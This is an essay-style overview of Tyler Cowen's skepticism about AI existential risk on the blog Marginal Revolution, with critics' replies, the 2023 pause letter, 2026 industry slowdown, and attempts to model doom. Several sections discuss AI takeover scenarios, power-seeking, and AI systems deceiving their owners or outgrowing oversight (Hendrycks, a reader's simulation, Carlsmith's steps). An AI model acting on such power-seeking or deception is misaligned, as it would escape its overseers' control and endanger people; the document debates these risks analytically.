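# Marginal Revolution and AI Doom: The Skepticism of Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok

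## The blog, its authors and the ideas they brought to AI

Marginal Revolution is an economics blog that Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, both professors at George Mason University in Virginia, have written since August 2003. Since 2023 Cowen has used it to argue against high estimates of the risk that AI destroys humanity, and against halting AI development because of that risk. He wrote most of the posts on the subject, and his opinions are not necessarily Tabarrok's.

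An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. "AI doom" is the informal name for such a catastrophe when AI causes it, and "p(doom)" is the probability a person gives it. Definitions of p(doom) vary, and the same person could give a different number under each one. The newsletter Faster, Please! defines it as the odds of an existential catastrophe from advanced AI this century, while the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, whose paper the newsletter discusses, count only human extinction after superintelligent AI arrives.

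Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Burden (2023) described the problem as unsolved and traced the worry behind it back to *Frankenstein*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, but definitions vary a lot. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the American think tank FAI, defines it strictly as AI that is better than the best human at any cognitive task, and notes that some of FAI's scholars think coding agents already meet looser definitions. Cowen, who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe but has few doubts about its abilities, uses a loose definition and took OpenAI's o3 model, released in 2025, as a sign that AGI had arrived.

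### A blog and its offshoots

When the blog began, Cowen hoped for 5,000 readers, most of them academics, he recalled in Conversations with Tyler's *Celebrating Marginal Revolution's 20th Anniversary* (2023). Tabarrok remembered that other academics looked down on blogging at first, but that after about five years well-known theorists began sending in their papers, hoping for a mention. He said economics blogging peaked in 2008–2010, when leading macroeconomists tried to make sense of the financial crisis in blog posts and Treasury officials invited bloggers in to talk. Around that time, a survey of 299 American economics professors asked for their favorite blogs. Greg Mankiw's came first, with Marginal Revolution close behind.

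Most competing blogs have since gone quiet. *Twenty Years of Marginal Revolution* (2023), a post on the blog Market Design, describes Marginal Revolution as perhaps the most significant economics blog of general interest, and the Library of Congress archives it. Cowen and Tabarrok have kept it free, and for most of its history they have averaged four or five posts a day. Many of Cowen's are very short. He said in the anniversary conversation that he assumes the reader knows everything and supplies no context, and that when he once turned off the comments for two weeks, readers complained that they could no longer tell what he meant. Some of the disagreement over his AI posts is likewise about what a compressed paragraph commits him to.

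Tabarrok wrote on Marginal Revolution (2023) that the blog had led to other projects, including a textbook, the free online courses of Marginal Revolution University, Cowen's interview podcast Conversations with Tyler, and a grant program, Emergent Ventures. In Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (2018), Cowen said that the program funds projects too odd, small or foreign for other foundations, and that he makes the final decision himself. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Tyler Cowen's Free-Market Think Tank Takes Innovative Approach to Tech Grants* (2019) reported that the program had raised more than $4.25 million by May 2019, including $1 million from Peter Thiel's foundation.

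Some Emergent Ventures money goes to AI. EA Forum's *Emergent Ventures* records that in April 2022 Cowen announced a special fund for talented AI researchers in emerging economies, which he did not restrict to safety work. In March 2023 he wrote that he had funded some alignment research through the program, and *Emergent Ventures, 34th cohort* (Cowen 2024) lists a grant for AI safety to a sixteen-year-old in Singapore. So he supports alignment research as useful technical work.

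### Three books and a movement

In his short book *The Great Stagnation* (2011), Cowen argued that American growth had slowed because the country had used up its "low-hanging fruit": free land, the easy gains from sending more children to school, and a run of great inventions in transport, refrigeration, electricity and communications. He said this was why the median wage had stagnated since 1973. A reader who accepts this diagnosis comes to AI worried that new technology has arrived too slowly for fifty years.

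In *Average Is Over* (2013), Cowen predicted that as machines improved, high earners would use machine intelligence to get better and better results, while people who could not or would not learn to work with it would face poor prospects. He expected the steady life in the middle to disappear.

*Stubborn Attachments* (2018) presents Cowen's moral theory. He argues that societies should maximize the rate of sustainable economic growth while respecting near-absolute human rights. His argument depends on compounding. After a century, an economy that grows at 3 percent a year is about nineteen times its original size, compared with about seven times at 2 percent. Cowen told Wiblin to imagine that our ancestors a thousand years ago had accepted a growth rate one percentage point lower because they did not care about distant descendants. Those descendants, he said, would now live in extreme poverty.

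The argument also depends on Cowen's view that future well-being should not be discounted. He has no objection to a firm discounting future money when it weighs a project, as economists routinely do, but his moral discount rate is zero. At 5 percent a year, eight billion lives five hundred years from now would count for about a fifth of one life today, which he finds as absurd as caring less about people because they live far away.

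Effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, mostly agree with him about that. Many of them conclude that preventing extinction matters more than almost anything else, while Cowen concludes this about growth. The book leaves more room for their conclusion than his later posts might suggest. Wiblin read him a passage that puts three questions at the center of politics: how to raise growth, how to make civilization more stable, and how to deal with environmental problems. Cowen agreed that it was a key passage. Growth that ends in catastrophe is not sustainable, so people can accept Cowen's whole framework and still want to slow AI down if they think it threatens the stability of civilization more than he does.

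In 2019 Cowen and Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, turned the concern with growth into a research agenda. Writing in *The Atlantic*, they proposed a field called "progress studies" to study why some places and periods advance faster than others, and how to bring about more progress. A loose movement of writers, researchers and funders has adopted the name. Its members tend to count delay as a harm, and Cowen does the same throughout his writing about AI.

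### Checking the early predictions

In Marginal Revolution's *Predictions from Average is Over* (2023), Cowen listed fifteen forecasts from the 2013 book and judged that many had come true or were about to. He was grading himself, and few of the forecasts carry a date or a threshold. It is hard to say, for example, what would refute the claim that marketing will keep rising in importance. A few forecasts are firmer. He correctly predicted that there would be a major breakthrough in the power and generality of AI within a foreseeable period, and that cheating with AI would become a serious problem, starting in chess.

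The central forecast, about who gains, is still unsettled. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that the answer depends on which tasks AI takes over. If it removes the simple parts of an occupation, the remaining work demands more expertise, fewer people can do it, and their wages rise. If it removes the hardest parts, more people qualify and wages tend to fall, even though productivity has gone up. This complicates Cowen's picture, because a professional may be excellent at working with AI and still lose income when AI lets many others do the same job.

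The economists Lukas Althoff and Hugo Reichardt have built a model in which AI raises wages substantially and reduces inequality, nearly the opposite of what Cowen predicted. Lazarevski (2026) disputes the model in *The Great AI Displacement* and expects a harsher labor market. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, Cowen thinks the main problem of the AI age is adjusting to a new reality, not mass unemployment. That roughly fits the book, in which he predicted a widening gap between workers more than a world without work.

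Cowen made two forecasts with dates in an interview with Jon Baskin of the magazine *The Point* shortly before GPT-4 came out in March 2023, excerpted in Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*. He said that people would have individual AI tutors in virtually every field within a year, which was right as a forecast of what would be available. He also said that AI would write about half of all computer code within two years or so. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, reported in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, so Cowen was probably early, though the share at the leading AI laboratories has since passed half.

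In the interview, Cowen also gave an early reason for dismissing doom. He had never found it convincing that AI would "turn us into paper clips" (a reference to a thought experiment in which an AI with a trivial goal consumes the world to achieve it). He said a language model does not think and does not interact with the physical world in a way that would let it do such a thing. That reason is weaker now that developers routinely give models the means to browse the web, run programs and spend money. In his March 2023 essay, Cowen relies instead on the claim that nobody can foresee the consequences of so large a change.

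### Effective altruists, rationalists and Robin Hanson

Many arguments for AI doom were first developed by the rationalists, the community around the forum LessWrong and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Cowen's circles have long overlapped with theirs. Marginal Revolution's "Blogs We Like" list includes Astral Codex Ten, by the rationalist writer Scott Alexander. Wiblin, a prominent effective altruist, told Cowen that reading Marginal Revolution had prompted him to study economics. For years, though, Cowen said little about AI risk. *Why so little AI risk on rationalist-adjacent blogs?*, a post by a rationalist, quotes him as writing that the subject "makes my head hurt."

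Cowen was more forthcoming in *The Philosophy of Effective Altruism*, an online talk he gave for the University of St Andrews in December 2022. He began by praising effective altruism for attracting more talented young people than any other movement he knew of, which he had noticed among applicants to Emergent Ventures, and for forcing a rethink of traditional charity, which he considered a train wreck. He entirely agreed with the movement on malaria nets and pandemic preparation.

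Cowen disagreed with effective altruists about existential risk. He thought war, and nuclear war above all, was a larger danger than AGI, and said he worried about it at least fifty times more than some effective altruists he knew. He conceded that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but he saw no obvious way for them to recover. He also argued that even a tiny yearly risk accumulates. He gave no figure, but a yearly risk of one in a thousand, for example, would mean a 63 percent chance of at least one such war in a thousand years. If civilization as we know it probably has less than a millennium left, he argued, then plans for trillions of people across the galaxy in thirty thousand years begin to resemble Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an enormous prize outweighs every ordinary consideration.

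This is a good argument against basing the case for AI safety on the far future. It is much weaker against someone who expects dangerous AI within a few decades, because that person is worried about the eight billion people alive now, and the stakes are large even without counting future people across the galaxy.

Cowen said that even if researchers aligned 97 percent of powerful AI systems, which would be a phenomenal result, the remaining 3 percent could still reproduce and take over. He gave this as a reason not to expect much from alignment research, and added that people who obsess over alignment may have made AI riskier by spreading ideas about how it could do harm. But his argument assumes, as the pessimists do, that a small number of misaligned systems can defeat everyone else. Taken at face value, it supports a high p(doom). Cowen avoided that conclusion by changing the question.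 He said that no one can stop AI everywhere, so the choice is whether the United States or China gets there first.

The talk is also useful for comparing Cowen with Robin Hanson, a George Mason colleague who writes the blog Overcoming Bias and has been arguing about AI doom for much longer. In 2008 Hanson debated Yudkowsky on whether a single AI system could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson thought this unlikely because he expected progress to come from many modest innovations across many organizations. He has also suggested that people might think of AIs as humanity's descendants, whose values will drift from ours as each human generation's values drift from those of its ancestors.

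Cowen could not easily say the same. He told the St Andrews audience that he had asked William MacAskill, a philosopher and leader of effective altruism, whether MacAskill would fight for the humans if aliens invaded, or first work out whether the aliens would get more happiness from the planet. Cowen thinks nearly everyone would simply fight, and that some partiality toward our own kind is inescapable in ethics. According to a post on Econlib, an economics site, Cowen and Hanson also differ more broadly in temperament. Hanson tends to see individuals who pursue their own interests or send signals, whereas Cowen sees people who pick up one another's habits.

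### Mood affiliation

Cowen's best-known idea about how people argue is "mood affiliation", which he explained in Marginal Revolution's *The fallacy of mood affiliation* (2011). He wrote that people commit the fallacy when they first choose a mood or attitude, then collect views that match it, and let the mood justify the views. In debates about growth, the mood is often optimism or pessimism, and opinions that ought to be independent all follow from it. One of his four examples is a person who dismisses a well-grounded account of a particular environmental problem because they know that air and water have become cleaner.

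One Econlib contributor thought the idea important but complained that three of Cowen's four examples do not fit the definition. Bryan Caplan, another colleague at George Mason, recognized himself in the environmental example. In *An Urgent Defense of Optimism*, on Bet On It, he admitted feeling an urgent need to answer pessimism, but replied that if things have improved more than people think, the improvement deserves the emphasis.

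The term fits Cowen's complaint in 2023 that people argue themselves into existential worry about AI and grow more pessimistic the longer they talk. On this view, their gloom comes first and the scenarios follow. Yet two of his original examples are about optimists who feel compelled to dispute pessimistic claims, and in the anniversary conversation he described himself and Tabarrok as "sunny and optimistic, as always." His critics can therefore fairly ask whether he would accept a strong argument for doom.

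They also make a complementary charge, which draws on Caplan. In a post on Econlib, he accepted that moods lead people into error but pointed out that some moods are themselves symptoms of error. He called one such symptom the "missing mood." In *Musk's non-missing mood*, Muehlhauser (2021) applied the phrase to machine learning researchers who put the chance that AI destroys civilization at 5, 15 or even 40 percent yet seem neither upset nor inclined to do anything about it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist writer, made a similar demand of Cowen in 2023. He argued that if the race with China really does force America to take a terrible risk, Americans should take it with heavy hearts and not pretend that an unknown risk is close to zero.

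A missing mood is some evidence that a researcher does not believe the number he has just given, and a mood that never changes is some evidence that a person has stopped listening. But both charges can be true of someone who is right, and neither helps determine what the number should be.

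## Radical uncertainty and the case against a pause

Cowen's main answer to anyone who asks for a p(doom) is that nobody can know it. Cowen (2023) argued this in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a Marginal Revolution essay published on 27 March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4 came out. The online magazine The Free Press reprinted it that spring. The essay contains a lot of history and very little about how AI works, because Cowen thinks the technical details distract people from the larger point.

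### The essay, step by step

1. Most living Americans have known physical safety under American dominance, and no truly radical technological change. Cowen calls this a bubble "outside of history." AI will end the technological calm, and the conflicts over Ukraine and Taiwan may end the rest.
2. Nobody foresaw what fire, printing or fossil fuels would do. People can forecast the near-term effects of such a technology, imperfectly, but not the medium-term or long-term ones. Printing helped to bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, and it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Anyone replaying history would still choose to have it.
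3. The right attitude to AI is therefore "radical agnosticism." Every specific future is unlikely, and human extinction is one "distant possibility" among many.
4. Long argument breeds pessimism. Destroying is easier than creating, so the end of the world is easy to describe, while it is hard to explain how a complicated future would hang together. People who keep arguing talk themselves into "an illusion of predictability."
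5. Standing still is not an option. The calm is ending with or without AI, so people can only choose whether they get something in return for the upheaval.
6. "So we should take the plunge."

Even so, Cowen still supports alignment research.

Radical uncertainty, as Cowen uses the term, is ignorance so deep that nobody can attach well-founded probabilities to the outcomes. He appeals to the reader's "inner Hayekian (Popperian?)". The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no single mind can gather the knowledge scattered through a society, and the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict future discoveries without already having made them. Cowen also mocks the "nine-part argument based upon eight new conceptual categories" that he associates with LessWrong. His underlying point is sound, because if an argument needs nine independent claims and each has an 80 percent chance of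 being true, the chance that all nine are true is only 13 percent. People who have spent years with such an argument rarely discount it that heavily.

### Alexander's three reconstructions

Scott Alexander replied a few days later on Astral Codex Ten with *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander said he would normally restate an opponent's case in its strongest form before attacking it, but he could not work out what that was here and tried three possible versions.

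Perhaps Cowen meant that things almost never kill humanity, so without strong evidence we should stay close to that low base rate. Alexander asked readers to imagine that astronomers had spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody knows what it will do, and no starship has ever killed anyone, but few people would find that comforting. Base rates also depend on what one counts. Of perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But about a dozen times, by Alexander's count, a more intelligent human-like species has arisen from an older one and replaced it, which suggests a risk near 100 percent.

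His evolutionary history is imprecise, since species can interbreed or die out for other reasons, but he only needs a second plausible comparison, and this is one. He does not mention another flaw in the count of inventions, which is that it could never include one that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to count it.

Alexander's second guess was that extinction has a 1 percent chance because it is one of, say, a hundred possible outcomes. The aliens might instead be missionaries, want to buy uranium, or be long dead. By this method, inventing another hundred stories about the starship would halve the estimated chance of extinction. The method works only if all the stories are equally likely and equally specific, and there is no reason to think they are.

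The last possibility was that a risk nobody can prove should count as zero. Alexander compared this to early 2020, when some doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people. It could, but nobody had done the studies yet.

At the time, he put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33 percent, so he too thought humanity would probably survive. He asked whether by a "distant possibility" Cowen meant 33 percent, the 5 to 10 percent that he took to be the median AI researcher's estimate, or 1 percent. He added that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50 percent probability, and that anyone with a different figure must be relying on something besides uncertainty.

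That last rule has the same defect as the hundred scenarios, because the probabilities depend on how one divides the future. If the options are "AI kills everyone" and "AI does not," each gets a probability of one half. Splitting the second into "AI leaves people alive but powerless" and "things go well" lowers the probability of extinction to one third. Pure ignorance therefore supports neither Alexander's alarm nor Cowen's calm, and Alexander's 33 percent rests on other arguments.

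A defender of Cowen could say that this is why no such number deserves trust. But then Cowen has to give up the word "distant," because someone who cannot attach a probability to extinction has no grounds for calling it unlikely. A milder agnosticism, on which everyone should be less sure, would lower Yudkowsky's estimate and raise a confident optimist's.

### Mowshowitz's reply

Zvi Mowshowitz, who usually agrees with Cowen, went through the essay almost line by line. He thinks nearly every major invention has been good, and that most of the technologies societies have suppressed would have been too. He was happy for GPT-4 to go ahead. His objection concerns AI more intelligent than people, which he does not regard as a tool.

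He first disputed Cowen's history. He did not feel that he had been living outside history, because in his lifetime people had gone from rotary telephones to spending most of the day online, and Covid had overturned daily life within weeks. He also thought that people could have predicted more than Cowen allows. An observer of the first humans with fire could not have foreseen cities or steam engines, but might well have guessed, if only vaguely, that these animals would multiply, dominate the Earth and destroy much of what other animals depend on, which is what the other animals would most need to know.

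Mowshowitz's main argument about AI is vague in the same way. Suppose developers build a system that is more intelligent than people, runs faster and can copy itself. Sooner or later someone will give it an ambitious goal. Taking control of the future is a good way to achieve almost any ambitious goal, so by default the system will do that if it can, and humans will lose their say in what happens. He thinks many different sequences of events lead to this outcome. If he is right, the arithmetic of the nine-part argument does not apply, because if one sequence doesn't happen, another still could. The probability of catastrophe is then the sum of the probabilities of all these sequences, however unlikely each one is.

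He also argued that someone who really had no idea what a powerful AI would do should expect a bad result, since most possible arrangements of matter contain nothing that people value. This is weaker than his main argument, because developers train models on human writing and select for behavior that people like, rather than choosing an arrangement of matter at random. Whether such training will still work on much more capable systems depends on how AI works, and neither man can settle that by reflecting on uncertainty. Some premises of his main argument could also be false. One AI might not be able to overpower a world full of other AIs and the people using them, and good alignment work might produce systems that do not seek control.

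In response to the claim that long argument breeds pessimism, Mowshowitz said he hardly ever heard anyone reason from the ease of destruction. He thinks the world suits people because human intelligence has been shaping it without a rival, and that this is about to change. Cowen could still be right that a vivid disaster is easier to imagine than a complicated success, which is a fair reason to be suspicious of one's own pessimism. But Cowen also describes a bias in the other direction when he writes that most of us are psychologically unable to imagine living through great historical change. That inability could lead people to underestimate a catastrophe as easily as overestimate one.

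So the first four steps do not show that the risk is low. Cowen moved toward putting the burden of proof on the people who fear extinction. According to the episode description he reproduced that May in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), he thought they needed to make a more convincing case. He was also asking them for a formal model.

### Boarding the plane

The fifth step does not depend on the others. Even someone who accepts a 10 percent risk of catastrophe might agree that AI is coming anyway and that refusing it would forfeit the benefits. Cowen anticipated the objection that nobody would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land, and he replied that staying on the ground is impossible.

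Mowshowitz granted much of this. He had no hope of preventing GPT-5 and knew nobody who did. But if everyone on Earth must eventually board some plane, he wrote, he would get to work on airplane safety. AI will arrive, but how soon, in what order and with how much preparation are still open questions. Cowen has a good argument against trying to preserve the world of 2022, but the people he uses it against are asking for much less than that.

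In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Aschenbrenner looked for a position between the two. He expects AGI to be the most powerful weapon ever made, and compared the debate to the early argument over Covid, when one loud camp wanted lockdown forever and another wanted to let the virus spread. The better policy was to produce vaccines as fast as possible and rely on masks and voluntary distancing in the meantime. For AI, he proposed an alignment program modeled on Operation Warp Speed, the American crash program for Covid vaccines. Cowen already supports alignment research, so the two men disagree about scale and urgency. A government would spend heavily on such a program only if it thought the danger was near, and Cowen says nobody can know whether it is.

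Cowen also argued for going ahead with AI by asking what kind of civilization turns away from more intelligence. He wondered whether a society with so little confidence might perish with or without AI. Mowshowitz answered that it would be one that wants to survive. He would welcome technology that made people or their children more intelligent, but he objected to creating alien minds that nobody knows how to control.

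### The open letter

The question of slowing down became public two days after Cowen's essay. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported on an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and joined by all the key developers, with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the pause to agree on shared safety rules. In the longer run, the signatories wrote, developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and more powerful systems should require stronger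 justification for that confidence.

Mowshowitz wrote in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* that Cowen was "very opposed to a pause" and quickly amplified everyone who agreed. The essay already contained most of Cowen's reasons.

One was the loss of benefits. Cowen expects immense gains from cheap intelligence, including help against other existential risks, and a pause would delay them. He did not try to measure this loss, but it can be roughly estimated. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a six-month delay would mean about three million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, a pause would save as many lives in expectation if it lowered the probability of extinction by 0.04 percentage points, or about one chance in 2,700. Other assumptions would change the figure, but the lost benefits outweigh the case for a pause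 only if the pause does almost nothing for safety.

Cowen's argument about China is more serious, because it implies that a pause could make things worse. Americans lead in AI, he wrote, and if they wait they may get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. Mowshowitz illustrated how this could be true with figures he did not endorse, in which humanity has a 50 percent chance of dying if America builds AGI quickly and a 75 percent chance if China builds it first. On those numbers, a pause that cut the American risk to 40 percent would still be a mistake if it had more than about a 29 percent chance of handing China the lead.

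The argument is strongest for people who worry mainly about who will control AI. If nobody can control it, the nationality of the company that builds it matters much less, and the 75 percent in the example needs a justification, such as evidence that Chinese developers would be less careful. Mowshowitz complained that each side's belief in an unavoidable race makes it faster and less safe.

The signatories had asked for a pause that included everyone, which would remove the problem if other countries joined. Cowen thought getting them to join was hopeless. "We can't even resurrect the WTO or make the UN work," he wrote, or stop the war in Ukraine. His examples are all failures, but the United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties limiting nuclear weapons, and they distrusted each other at least as much as Washington and Beijing do now. Still, missiles are easier to count than training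 runs, and six months is a very short time to negotiate anything. Cowen's doubts were well founded for the pause the letter proposed, but less so for a slower effort to reach an agreement.

He also told Roberts that people worried about AI were too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state to guard against a risk that is far from certain. A worldwide limit on training would need inspectors, and governments do not readily give up such powers.

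### What regulation Cowen accepts

Cowen does not oppose all oversight of AI. In a Bloomberg column, he was skeptical of licensing. He wrote that the technology is too general for anyone to predict its uses, that some harms will be the fault of users rather than the company, and that licensing regimes tend to get caught up in bureaucratic and political squabbles. Yet he ended the column by urging the United States to act immediately.

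He has also argued that American AI companies are more constrained than legislation alone suggests. In Marginal Revolution's *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation* (2026), which draws on his March column for The Free Press, he noted that Congress had passed no explicit rules for the large general-purpose models and that an executive order had limited what the states could do. But general liability law still applies, a few states have their own laws, and the major companies keep the national security authorities informed of their progress. Cowen called this "off the books" soft regulation. It became much stricter in June 2026, when the federal government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. Informal oversight can evidently move fast, but companies and the public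 have little way of knowing in advance what will trigger it.

### The companies ask for a slower pace

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on AI companies, including Anthropic, to slow down. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes its opening, where Amodei predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth, then says that the risks are serious. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day. He also promised to match Amodei's commitment to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have.

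By that evening, according to Parekh, the heads of xAI and Google DeepMind had also agreed to slow down. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had opposed slowing down two days before. The companies wanted the government to make the slower pace binding on everyone. Parekh calls the agreement the first brake the industry had applied to itself. The earlier brakes were the government's intervention in June and the OpenAI board's brief dismissal of Altman in November 2023.

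This was a milder proposal than the six-month halt of 2023, but it came from people Cowen could not easily dismiss as readers of old LessWrong posts. Amodei shares Cowen's expectations about the benefits but disagrees with him about the danger and about what a slowdown can achieve. An economist might suspect another motive, since companies that already lead an industry can profit from rules that hold back their rivals. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), an article from The Conversation, raised a similar suspicion in its headline, which questioned whether this was a safety pause or "a strategic retreat." Parekh reported that Washington and Beijing had both passed on international cooperation, which fits Cowen's prediction, at least over the first weekend.

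Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, mentions that Cowen had also been challenging people worried about AI that month to name predictions an investor could use. On 22 October, Cowen returned to regulation, as EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026) reported. He argued that AI could stay lightly regulated for now because much of the American economy ends up overregulated once rules arrive, and overregulation "will have decades, maybe centuries, to catch up." He gave no data and did not define how much regulation would be too much.

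The claim is in tension with the 2023 essay, because it is a long-range forecast and Cowen holds that nobody can make such forecasts about AI. He might answer that the habits of regulators are better understood than the effects of a new technology, which is reasonable. The larger problem is that too little regulation now and too much later balance out only if society can recover from the early mistakes. People who fear extinction deny that it could, so the argument will persuade only readers who do not share that fear.

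### Tabarrok quotes Aaronson

On 19 September, a week after Amodei's essay, Tabarrok (2026) posted a long passage by the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson under the title *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. Tabarrok added no comment, so the post does not show whether he agrees.

Aaronson argues that the Singularity, when AI begins to transform the world faster than people can follow, has already started. He is sure that if he could send the previous few weeks' news back twenty years, his younger self would recognize it as the beginning. AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, along with dozens of other open problems in mathematics, and Aaronson no longer expects that anyone will ever need him to prove a theorem. He grants that talk of AI doom sounds like an apocalyptic religion and that Yudkowsky can seem like a messianic prophet. But he writes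 that people no longer have to rely on arguments and extrapolations when they can read the front page. He concludes that Yudkowsky correctly identified the greatest challenge civilization would face in our lifetimes, and admits that he himself was wrong.

Aaronson writes that there is still enormous uncertainty about what the rest of our lives will look like, and he does not say that Yudkowsky was right about extinction. Cowen could accept that uncertainty, and he called AI a transformational technology in 2023. But the passage counts against Cowen's second step, the claim that nobody can foresee where such a technology will lead. Yudkowsky and a few others said years in advance, when most experts disagreed, that advanced AI would become civilization's central problem. Their prediction was broad, like the guess that animals with fire would come to dominate the Earth, and by Aaronson's account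 it has come true. Their much more specific prediction of extinction has to be judged separately, because a person can be right about which technology will matter most and wrong about what it will do.

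## Demands for models, market bets and forecasts

Cowen thinks nobody can know the probability of doom, but he still challenges people who estimate it. In spring 2023 he asked them for a formal model, and since 2024 he has asked why they do not bet against the stock market. He also argues that most well-informed people have heard the case for doom and remain unpersuaded, which makes the views of skilled forecasters relevant.

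### "Model this!"

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competing companies and armies will end up with AI agents that deceive people and gain power, because selfish agents tend to win out over considerate ones. According to Cowen, Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 percent. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), Cowen called him a serious person but could not see why a verbal argument had convinced him so thoroughly. Biologists and economists have many mathematical models of selection, and Cowen wanted one for this argument.

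He wanted the model to reflect that people keep and recommend the AIs that please them. At least for a while, AIs will therefore evolve to please us, and few of us want ruthless assistants. He also wanted it to include contracts. Economists study how a principal can get good work from an agent whose effort is hard to observe. If the agent does not mind risk, the principal can make its reward depend entirely on results, which gives it a strong incentive to do the job well. An agent that dislikes risk needs some guaranteed reward, so it will slack a little. If an AI slacked completely, people might stop investing in it.

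Both assumptions describe today's commercial AI fairly well. But a contract works only while the principal can judge the results and withhold the reward, and Hendrycks is worried about AIs that could deceive their owners or take more than any contract offers. A system can also please people by hiding its mistakes. Cowen limited both assumptions to the early stages of AI, and Hendrycks fears the later stages more.

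Cowen still held much the same view in 2026, when he called the selection pressures on AI models "relatively benign" in *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*. He cautioned that armies will fund models that are good at killing, but he expects them to value obedience so highly that the danger would come from evil or mistaken people giving the orders.

In May 2023 he repeated the demand on EconTalk, the economist Russ Roberts's podcast, directing it at everyone who shares Yudkowsky's view. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, a forum post, quotes him as saying that after twenty years of serious discussion "there isn't a single model done." He said that people worried about Covid or climate change have models that anyone can inspect and test against data, and he invited people worried about AI to do the same. The post links to a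 question on the prediction site Manifold that would resolve to "yes" if Cowen publicly acknowledged by 15 October 2023 that someone had developed an actual mathematical model of the risk.

One reader built a small simulation in which alignment improves at first, then collapses when the AI's skill at deception overtakes people's ability to oversee it. He sent it to Cowen, and they agreed that it was cool but not evidence. That seems right, because the collapse follows from assuming that deception will outgrow oversight, which the two sides dispute.

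Another reader thought the request was misguided because so little is known about where AI is going that any mathematics would be a "pretense of knowledge." The phrase comes from the title of Hayek's Nobel lecture, which is awkward for Cowen, who had appealed to his readers' inner Hayekian in March. If nobody can foresee what AI will do, nobody can build a model like those epidemiologists have, and the worriers are not to blame for lacking one. Cowen could answer that he only demands a model from people who claim to know the probability. That is a good reply to someone who puts the probability at 80 percent, but not to someone who says only that the risk is too large to ignore.

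### Multiplying guesses

Readers also pointed to work that already existed. *Can we make sense of AI Doom?* (2023), a blogger's reply to the April post, passed on the writer Rohit Krishnan's version of the Drake equation, the formula in which astronomers multiply a string of uncertain factors to estimate the number of alien civilizations. The best-known attempt of this kind is Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith split the argument into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. These were his original estimates for the period up to 2070:

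| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build AI that plans, understands its situation and matches or beats people at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such AI without misaligned power-seeking than to build a flawed version that still looks useful | 40% | 21% |
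| Some of the flawed systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| This continues until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith reported this as roughly 5 percent, and later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents an interactive version, in which readers enter their own probabilities. One example in the article gives a risk of 0.37 percent. The researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave a median estimate of 9.15 percent, but their estimates varied so much that the model's builders fitted a second probability distribution to the disagreement. On that distribution, about one expert in ten would put the risk above 17 percent. The builders remark that two experts on AI risk may well give 15 and 80 percent for the same event,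 while it would be unusual for two meteorologists to differ that much about the chance of rain. A few reviewers were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's steps at all. If many different routes lead to catastrophe, as Mowshowitz believes, a single chain of steps leaves most of them out.

Multiplying guesses cannot reveal anything new about AI, but it can help people find out where they disagree. Two people whose final numbers are far apart may discover that they differ on only one step. The model's builders compare this with a long dispute over old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, in which 20 of 22 organizations agreed on a plan once modeling had focused them on specific assumptions. But people could measure the platforms and the fish, while nobody can yet measure how hard it will be to align an AI system that does not exist.

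An economic model is more informative when its conclusion is not simply one of its assumptions. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) studied an economy in which profit-maximizing firms use AI to produce goods and to produce and promote more AI. Some machines are biased toward producing more machines rather than what people want to consume. Firms could remove these machines if they could observe perfectly what each machine was doing. When they cannot, the self-promoting machines spread and destabilize every efficient arrangement, and in the only stable competitive outcome, human consumption falls to catastrophic levels.

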